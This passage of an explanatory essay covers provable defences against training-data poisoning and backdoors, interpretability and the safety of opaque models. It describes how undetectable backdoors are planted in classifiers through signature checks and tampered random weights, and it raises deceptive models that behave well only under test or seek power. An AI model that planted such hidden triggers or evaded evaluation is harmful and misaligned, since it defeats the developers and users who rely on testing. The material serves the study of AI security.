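S can be any set of outcomes, so it can include every model with a backdoor, whatever the trigger. The developer doesn't have to know which behaviour to worry about, which is an advantage over methods that certify one answer at a time.

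The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows. If two datasets differ in k examples, we can change those examples one at a time and apply the inequality at each step. Each step contributes a factor of e^ε, so the total factor is e^(kε). The table shows how the bound grows with k when ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, for a harmful outcome that had a 1% chance without poison.

| Poisoned examples | Factor | Highest possible chance of the harmful outcome |
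|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 25 | 12 | 12% |
| 50 | 148 | No useful limit |
| 250 | 72 billion | No useful limit |

For 250 examples, the factor is e^25. Reducing it to 2.7 would require an ε of 0.004, and the extra noise would make the model less accurate. In the voting method, the required margin grows only in proportion to the number of poisoned examples.

These limits also describe the worst case. Sosnin and colleagues cite audits in which real privacy attacks achieved less than the guarantee allowed. Several researchers have looked for tighter guarantees that account for the particular data and training method.

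### Tracking every possible training run

Sosnin and colleagues certify an ordinary training run, without the changes to training that voting and added noise require. They calculate a region that must contain the final parameters, whatever the attacker does within the limit. Any property that holds for every set of parameters in that region also holds for the trained model.

The three-parameter review classifier can illustrate the method. Suppose an attacker may flip the label of the first review, which is positive and has three positive words and two negative ones. After one training step from zero, the weight on negative words, w₂, is 0.10 with the correct label and −0.10 with the flipped one. The bias, b, is 0.05 with the correct label and −0.05 with the flipped one. The method carries only the ranges between these values into later steps, −0.10 to 0.10 for w₂ and −0.05 to 0.05 for b.

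The second review is negative and contains three negative words. Training on it lowers w₂ by 0.3 × p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong answer, "positive". From the ranges for w₂ and b, p must lie between 0.413 and 0.587. The final w₂ therefore lies between:

−0.10 − 0.3 × 0.587 = −0.276 and 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.413 = −0.024

Both ends of the range are below zero, which proves the classifier will count negative words against a review even if the attacker flips the first label.

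Only two values of w₂ can occur, −0.224 and −0.076. The calculated range is wider because it combines the lowest starting value with the largest step, although the two never occur together. This extra width makes the method incomplete. For instance, the bias ends at −0.009 or −0.091, but its calculated range runs from −0.109 to 0.009, so the method cannot certify that the bias is negative even though both possible values are.

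In a long training run, the slack can grow until the region is too large to prove anything. Sosnin and colleagues can reduce the slack by using more computation at each step, but they can't eliminate it.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the worst-case harm exactly. The method writes the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one system of equations and inequalities, in which some unknowns are numbers and others are yes-or-no decisions. A solver then searches for the changes to the data that do the most harm. If it solves the problem fully, the developer has the worst attack and a proof that no other attack is worse. This is the first method for gradient-trained models that is both sound and complete.

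This takes an enormous amount of computation because the system needs a yes-or-no unknown for each unit of the network, each time an example passes through it. A network with 100 hidden units and 10 passes through 1,000 examples needs a million such unknowns. Solving problems of this type is NP-hard in general. Sosnin and colleagues demonstrate exact certification only for small, linear models. They suggest using the method to see what optimal attacks look like and where methods that need less computation overestimate the harm an attack could do.

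Both methods also assume a fixed random seed and a fixed order of the data. In the exact method, each poisoned example must have the same position in that order as the example it replaces. Such a certificate covers only one training run, so the same dataset in a different order would need a new one.

One method uses the neural tangent kernel to produce sound and complete certificates against flipped labels in graph neural networks, but these certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks.

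### How much poison any learner can withstand

Better certification methods might tighten these guarantees, but no training method can beat certain limits proved in learning theory. In 1988 Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied malicious noise, in which an attacker who knows everything about the learner controls a share η of the training examples. They proved that no method can guarantee an error rate below η/(1 − η).

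To see why, suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of input, unrelated to one another, and 100 correct training examples of each. The attacker adds 100 examples of one kind with the opposite label. The training data now has 100 examples of that kind with each label, and the learner has no way to tell which are genuine. It may get every input of that kind wrong, which is 1% of all inputs. The poison fraction η is 100/10,100, so η/(1 − η) is also exactly 1%.

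A little poison need not do much harm on average, but the average is the wrong measure for a targeted attack. In the example, the attacker could have chosen any of the 100 kinds. An attacker who knows which question the model will face can aim all the poison at it, and poisoning less than 1% of the data is enough to make the answer a coin toss.

Hanneke and colleagues (2022) worked out the general rule for this case, in which the attacker knows the test input and the learner does not. They assumed that some model in the learner's class fits the clean data perfectly. The lowest error rate that any method can guarantee is then proportional to:

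VC dimension × poison fraction

The standard measure of a class's capacity is its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can give every possible combination of labels, so in the example it is 100. The proof in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a voting method based on Levine and Feizi's. Voting is therefore close to the best any defender can do without knowing anything else about the data.

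For large networks, the rule gives almost no protection. Zhang and colleagues trained networks that memorised random labels for 50,000 photographs, which strongly suggests a VC dimension of at least about that size. One poisoned photograph in 50,000 would then bring the product to 1. But the rule describes the worst possible data, such as unrelated kinds of input, where learning about one doesn't help with the others. Real photographs of dogs have a lot in common, so correctly labelled photographs of other dogs may help protect the one the attacker has chosen. Nobody has described this common structure precisely enough to prove how much it helps.

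### Backdoors that no inspection can find

A developer might examine the finished model for a backdoor instead of proving that training was safe. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that in some cases this is hopeless. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model to decide on loans. The model is accurate, but the company can get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested.

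Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a valid signature for a message, and a public key, which anyone can use to check it. The company adds a signature check that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the new classifier gives whatever answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original.

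Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, exist. However, this backdoor is hidden only from people who can query the model but can't inspect it. An engineer who reads the model's code or weights might notice that part of it checks signatures.

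The second construction hides the backdoor even from people with all the weights and the training data, but only in simple networks with one hidden layer. One of them is a classifier based on random Fourier features:

f(x) = sign of the sum of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Normally the developer draws the first-layer weights gᵢ at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret key. Adding the key to an input shifts the phase of every cosine feature by almost exactly half a turn. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), all the features change sign, and so does the answer.

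Detecting this backdoor would require distinguishing the attacker's distribution from the usual one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can do this if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. They give a similar construction for a network whose hidden units output zero for negative sums. That construction is secure if it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of points all linked to one another, hidden in an otherwise random network of links.

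In all these constructions, the attacker is a dishonest supplier who controls the training. For the two simple networks, the supplier could even run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Someone who plants text on the web has much less power, so the theorems do not show whether poisoned web text can produce an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through data alone would usually leave statistical traces that existing methods can find.

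Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether their hidden backdoors could survive if gradient descent then adjusts all the layers, as it does in modern networks. The signature backdoor can survive further training. They show how to convert any network into one that computes the same function but has zero gradient for every possible loss, so gradient descent never changes it.

A client can still protect itself without finding the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a proof that the company ran the training as agreed, although producing such a proof takes far more computation than training. Or it could average the model's answers over several copies of each input, each with different random noise added. This removes any backdoor whose trigger is much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger.

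### When a defender can win

Goldwasser and colleagues ask the defender to judge a model without being shown a suspicious input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, who worked at ARC, give the defender an easier task, which is to decide whether a particular input is triggering a backdoor. They define it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier f from some class.
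2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier f* from the same class. It must give the trigger a different label from f, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the complete classifier, and the attacker may alter it in any way the rules allow, not just by changing training data. A defender who guesses wins half the time.

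The random trigger gives the defender a chance. An example is the class of classifiers that label exactly one input 1 and every other input 0. If the attacker could choose both classifiers after seeing the trigger, it could choose an f that labels only the trigger 1 and an f* that labels only some other input 1. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a classifier from this class together with an input that it labels 0. The defender couldn't tell the two cases apart, because the "backdoored" classifier f* would in effect be f with a backdoor removed.

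With a random trigger and unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is:

1 − (a constant) × VC dimension × ε

or one half, if that is higher. The strategy that achieves this is to relearn the classifier from its own answers. The defender labels a sample of random inputs with the suspect classifier, uses them to predict the label of the input in question, and compares the prediction with the classifier's actual answer. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

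Suppose the backdoor affects one input in a million. About 82% of samples of 200,000 inputs will contain none of the affected ones, and so will show only the original behaviour. The proof gives the defender at least a 98.5% chance of winning if the VC dimension is 1,000, but guarantees nothing better than guessing if it is 50,000. High capacity favours the attacker, as in the rule by Hanneke and colleagues, because a flexible class contains more classifiers with isolated exceptions.

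This strategy can take exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues also prove that any class an efficient algorithm can learn from examples has an efficient defence. Sometimes defending is even easier than learning, as with decision trees. In a decision tree, an input follows a path of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, and only about one random input in a million reaches any given leaf 20 questions down. If a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and a backdoor affects fewer than one input in a trillion, the trigger must lie at least 20 questions deep in either the original tree or the backdoored one. A random trigger is that deep in the original less than 0.1% of the time, so it is almost always that deep in the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore flag every input that reaches a leaf that deep.

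No efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small programs, written as logic circuits. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, as does a form of obfuscation that scrambles programs so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. The attacker starts with a scrambled program whose answers look random, reverses its answer to the trigger, and scrambles it again. The reversed answer looks as random as any other, and the scrambling hides the change.

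A large neural network can imitate such a circuit, so no efficient defence can work for every network. A defence could still exist for the networks that ordinary training produces, which nobody has obfuscated on purpose. The positive results cover triggers drawn at random from ordinary inputs, but real attackers usually choose their triggers. The defender's guarantee doesn't cover an invented phrase that ordinary text never contains.

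### Whether recent breakthroughs undermine the proofs

The limits on learning and the guarantees from voting and differential privacy require no assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. The limits on detection do, and 2026 was a bad year for such assumptions. In October an AI system at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, takes time that grows as 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a research blog, the time that the new algorithm takes grows roughly as:

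2^(n × log log n / √log n)

None of the theorems above uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In most of them, a problem counts as hard if no algorithm solves it in polynomial time, such as n² or n¹⁰ steps. The new algorithm is much slower than that, and it doesn't carry over efficiently to every other hard problem. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, so it has no practical effect either.

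| Limit on detection | Assumption | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor in any classifier | One-way functions exist | None |
| Hidden backdoor in random Fourier features | Problems about arbitrary lattices are hard | None |
| Hidden backdoor in a simple network with one hidden layer | Planted cliques are hard to find | None |
| No efficient defence for small programs | One-way functions and obfuscation exist | None |

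The rows on planted cliques and obfuscation need explanation. Lower bounds on the time needed to find cliques in general have lost the support of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the difficulty of finding a clique planted in a random network is a separate assumption, which survives. The best-known construction of obfuscation, by Jain, Lin and Sahai, needs more than polynomial hardness. It assumes that certain problems take at least about 2^(n^c) steps for some c above zero, where c may be very small. The new algorithm takes longer than that for any c below 1, so this assumption survives too.

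In November, Anthropic published a more direct attack on lattices, a much faster quantum algorithm for some structured lattice problems. Current encryption standards use these problems because they are efficient. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports no improvement on ordinary computers, and none on unstructured lattices even with a quantum computer. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on arbitrary lattices, so their proof still stands. Martin's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. Smart's *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026) separately adapts the method behind the 3-SAT algorithm to lattice problems, but the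 resulting attacks are also slower than polynomial time and are not practical.

A proof that P equals NP would show that every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly, and that one-way functions cannot exist. The signature backdoor would then lose its protection, and the proof that small programs have no efficient defence would no longer hold. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) reports that whether P equals NP was still an open question as of 3 December 2026, and does not expect AI to settle it soon.

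## Whether opacity makes deployment unsafe

Companies already sell models that nobody can explain and nobody can prove free of planted behaviour. A common argument concludes that they should not, at least where mistakes are serious. It has four premises:

1. Nobody can explain, in general, why a large neural network gives the outputs it does.
2. Without an explanation, nobody can foresee how the network will behave in new conditions.
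3. Tests show only how it behaves in the conditions tested.
4. High-stakes uses bring new conditions, and they need more assurance than such tests can give.

Critics have attacked every premise, and some of them think the whole worry about explanation is a mistake.

### Models that people can read

The argument doesn't apply to models that people can explain. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urges developers to use these models for decisions about matters such as bail, parole and medical care.

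Rudin disputes the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for data made up of meaningful quantities such as a person's age or number of past offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

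Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules is about as accurate. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge who reads these rules can see that they leave out how serious the current crime is. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Long forms also lead to mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, the chance of at least one error in 130 is 1 − 0.99^130, or 73%.

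Some developers keep the opaque model and add a second, simpler one that imitates it and serves as an explanation. Rudin objects that an imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%. Even when the two agree, they may use different variables. Criminal history is correlated with race in US data, so the imitation could rely on race even if the original does not. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that an approximate explanation can still make doctors who use AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. That may well be true for ordinary patients, but an approximation is probably least reliable for unusual patients, the cases in which doctors most need warning.

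Rudin's case is convincing for bail decisions. It is much weaker for images. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains there, though some interpretability can be built in. Nobody has an interpretable model that can write software or drive through a city as well as a neural network can, so the choice for those uses is between an opaque model and a person.

### Foresight without explanation

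Defenders of opaque models often cite medicine to show that people can predict what a treatment will do without being able to explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. Treatments with a convincing explanation have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. Defenders therefore argue that a careful test of results deserves more trust than a plausible account of causes, and that patients will die if hospitals reject accurate models merely for being opaque.

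Testing a language model predicts its later behavior less reliably than a trial of aspirin predicts how the next patient will respond. Human bodies are much alike, but people constantly send language models new kinds of request, and an attacker can design one to make the model fail.

A model can learn a pattern that is accurate and still dangerous to use. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could safely go home would have put those patients in danger. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight on asthma. Arguably, the network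 correctly predicted what happens under normal care, and the mistake would lie in using it for a different decision without testing it for that use. But somebody has to notice that the decision is different, and a readable model makes that much easier.

Reliabilist philosophers hold that a belief can be justified if a reliable process produced it, even if no one can say how the process works. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends this view to machine learning. On Durán's account, evidence of an algorithm's reliability can come from its measured performance, from good scientific practice in building and using it, and from scrutiny by a community of experts.

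On this account, high accuracy is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When they retrained it with random labels, it did no better than guessing, so the original result was not simply overfitting. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal because of their face. Looking inside the network would not have provided that justification, since it would only have shown how the network sorted the photographs.

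Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* defines link uncertainty as a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent. Even a completely transparent model can have this problem. The economist Thomas Schelling simulated segregation with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. Anyone can follow every step, but the model could not explain why real cities are segregated until researchers gathered evidence, years later, about where people prefer to live. Sullivan is concerned with scientific understanding, not safety, but link uncertainty can also arise in deployment, where a developer might know exactly how a model works without knowing whether it suits the conditions in which people will use it.

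Explanation is neither always necessary nor sufficient for foresight. That damages the second premise as stated, but it is hard to find much in reliabilism to replace it. According to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022), nobody had yet established grounds for trusting a network's outputs that go beyond its past accuracy and do not depend on its inner logic. Durán tries to provide such grounds, using as one example the microscope, which scientists trust partly because the laws of optics guided its construction. Deep learning has no comparable theory, so for now the case for trusting a network rests mostly on its past accuracy.

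### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all inputs, and a developer tests it on n inputs drawn independently from the same source. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)^n. If p is 3/n, this chance is about e^(−3), or 5%. After n tests without a failure, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that:

failure rate ≤ 3/n

After 300 clean tests the failure rate is probably below 1%, and after 3 million it is probably below one in a million. One failure in n tests raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The rule requires no knowledge of how the model works, so it also applies to a black box.

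It does require that the model will meet the same mixture of inputs in use as it did in the tests. If the mixture changes, but no kind of input is more than k times as common in use as it was in testing, the limit becomes:

failure rate in use ≤ k × 3/n

Suppose a company tests its cars on roads where one mile in 10,000 runs through a construction site, then offers rides on roads where one mile in 100 does, so k is 100. If the cars drove 3 million test miles without a failure, the company can rule out a failure rate above one in a million miles on the test roads, but only a rate above one in 10,000 miles on the new roads.

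A backdoor is an extreme case of this. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one ordinary prompt in a billion. A developer who runs 3 million random tests has a 0.3% chance of seeing it, and will almost certainly conclude that the failure rate is below one in a million. That is correct for ordinary prompts, but an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every prompt. For the attacker's prompts, k is a billion and the formula gives an upper limit of 1,000, which is uninformative because a rate cannot exceed 1. The developer would need 3 billion random tests for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger, and no number of tests would be enough if ordinary text never contained the phrase.

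Developers can also search for failures deliberately instead of sampling at random. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes such an exercise in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). One team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But those teams knew that something was wrong, and a developer normally doesn't. A search that finds nothing also gives no figure like 3/n, because nobody knows how the inputs the searchers tried relate to the ones they didn't think of.

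The model in use must also be the model the developer tested. To run a network on a phone or a robot, developers often compress it, which makes it simpler but reduces its performance somewhat. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that compression favours simple shortcuts over the more complicated behaviour the developer intended. Updates raise the same problem because, strictly speaking, the number of tests, n, returns to zero whenever the weights change. Earlier tests count only if the new version behaves like the old one.

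### Driverless cars at a construction site

Waymo's driverless taxis rely partly on neural networks, and their record shows both the value and the limits of testing. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse. Even if some kind of accident had never happened in all those miles, the 3/n rule would only put its rate below one in 90 million miles.

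Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The company stopped the service in May 2026 after its cars had driven into freeway construction zones. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reports that Waymo spent six weeks updating the software to handle construction and emergency closures better before the cars returned at the end of July. On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

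On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The company says the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions. In *10 freeway closure*, a report on the recall of over 3,800 vehicles, ABC7 News says Waymo's cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times.

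The company's figures and the regulator's decision are consistent. Construction closures make up a tiny part of the 270 million miles, most of which the cars drove before or outside the freeway service, so even bad behaviour at closures would hardly show in the average. The episode supports the premise that tests cover only the conditions tested. It also shows that knowing which condition causes the trouble can be of little help in fixing it. After May everyone knew that the problem was construction zones, yet an update aimed at that problem did not solve it. Ordinary software fixes also fail, so opacity may not be the cause, but a developer who cannot predict what retraining will do to a network has one more reason to expect such failures.

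However, people could notice the cars' behaviour, and decide where the cars should stop driving, without having to explain it. The cars still give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, where the evidence in their favour is much better. If Waymo's figures are right, taking the cars off those streets because nobody can fully explain them would probably cause more injuries.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the safety figures are hard to interpret because the cars and their software keep changing. Each change sets the sample size back to zero. Reimer also thinks that robotaxis will need to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand, and that human drivers are only a reasonable starting point for comparison.

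Apart from public opinion, a good reason for a stricter standard is that a fault, unlike one driver's bad habit, can affect every car in a fleet on the same day, as the three cars at one closure suggest. Likewise, every copy of a language model with a backdoor would respond to the trigger.

### Uses that leave time for a check

A model needs far less assurance when somebody can check its output before it does any harm. Duede separates discovery, in which a model suggests ideas, from justification, in which people rely on its output as a finding or as the basis for a decision. Opacity matters only for justification. In one of Duede's examples, mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from several of its geometric properties. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The mathematicians worked out which geometric properties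 mattered most for its accuracy, guessed a formula, and corrected it when they found knots it failed for. They then proved the result, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the network worked.

A driverless car and an agent that runs commands on a computer both act before anyone checks their individual decisions, so all the evidence for their safety has to exist beforehand. In a review of the debate about medical AI, Blackman similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

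A human check has limits too, because when a model disagrees with a doctor and nobody can say why, the doctor has little basis for deciding which of them is wrong. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it hinders efforts to ensure that a model works beyond its training data and to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* (2024), by the philosophers Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, responds to the charge that a preference for readable models is a "lethal prejudice". Clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate black box, and an accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors refuse to use it. The three philosophers think this preference alone gives designers a reason to care about interpretability.

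Amodei worries about a more extreme case, in which a model deceives people or seeks power. Without seeing how a model works, people cannot predict whether it will do this and have trouble ruling it out. Opacity also makes it hard to find convincing evidence that such dangers exist, so sceptics and believers argue from theory. Asking the model helps little, because a deceptive one would give a reassuring answer. Amodei considers it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how highly autonomous systems work once those systems are central to the economy and national security. In 2025 he thought such systems might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

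Amodei proposed speeding up interpretability research, not ending the sale of models, and wanted it to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. That date is now close, and the best tools still account for only a small part of what a large model does. Anthropic also hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, which justifies some caution about Amodei's optimism but does not affect the argument about deception. The premise about tests is strongest for deception, because the 3/n rule holds only if a model behaves in use as it does in testing, and a deceptive model may behave well only when it detects a test.

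### What an explanation is for

Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argues that people who demand interpretability usually want something else, such as a justified decision or the absence of discrimination. Interpretability is one possible means to those ends, and treating it as the goal hides other means. For example, a bank could look for discrimination by comparing its model's decisions for similar applicants of different races. Krishnan also distinguishes causes from reasons. Identifying the pathway in a network that produced an answer does not justify the answer, much as describing a person's firing neurons would be an odd way to give their reasons. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, notes that Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for dropping the idea of interpretability.

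Krishnan's advice is sensible when the concern is discrimination, because the bank knows what to look for and can measure it. It helps less against a backdoor, because the developer does not know what to measure, and neither proofs nor control over the training data can yet replace understanding the model.

Existing law is mostly consistent with Krishnan's approach. It requires particular results, and requires reasons for a few kinds of decision. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where lenders must by law be able to explain their decisions and so cannot use some opaque models. California's order against Waymo, by contrast, will stay in force until the company demonstrates that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but it lets Waymo decide how they do so. The state revised the rules behind such orders on 28 April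 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the revision as the state's biggest regulatory change since it first allowed driverless cars in 2018. The revision increased oversight and enforcement, and also allowed heavy driverless vehicles on the roads.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 combines both approaches. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess whether a person is creditworthy.

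| Article | What it requires for high-risk systems | Explanation or performance |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | A design that lets the organisations using a system interpret its output and use it properly, with instructions that state its accuracy and known risks | Some of each, but no account of how the network computes an answer |
| 15 | Suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against data poisoning where appropriate | Performance |
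| 86 | For certain decisions, a clear explanation to the person affected of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Explanation of the decision, not of the network |

As adopted, the Act applied Articles 13 and 15 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2027 at the latest and the second to August 2028 at the latest, so the actual deadlines depend on whether, and in what form, that proposal became law.

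None of these articles requires a developer to remove inference-opacity, and it is hard to see how they could. Simon and colleagues observe that it is difficult to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. Amodei thinks it is too early to make companies run interpretability tests, because nobody yet knows what such a law should require. He would rather make them publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release.

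Article 15 has a similar gap on data poisoning. It requires developers to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data, but it does not specify how many poisoned examples a system must withstand or require a certificate. A developer can filter its data, record where the data came from and test the finished model, but nobody can currently prove that these measures would protect a large language model from an attacker with 250 poisoned documents.
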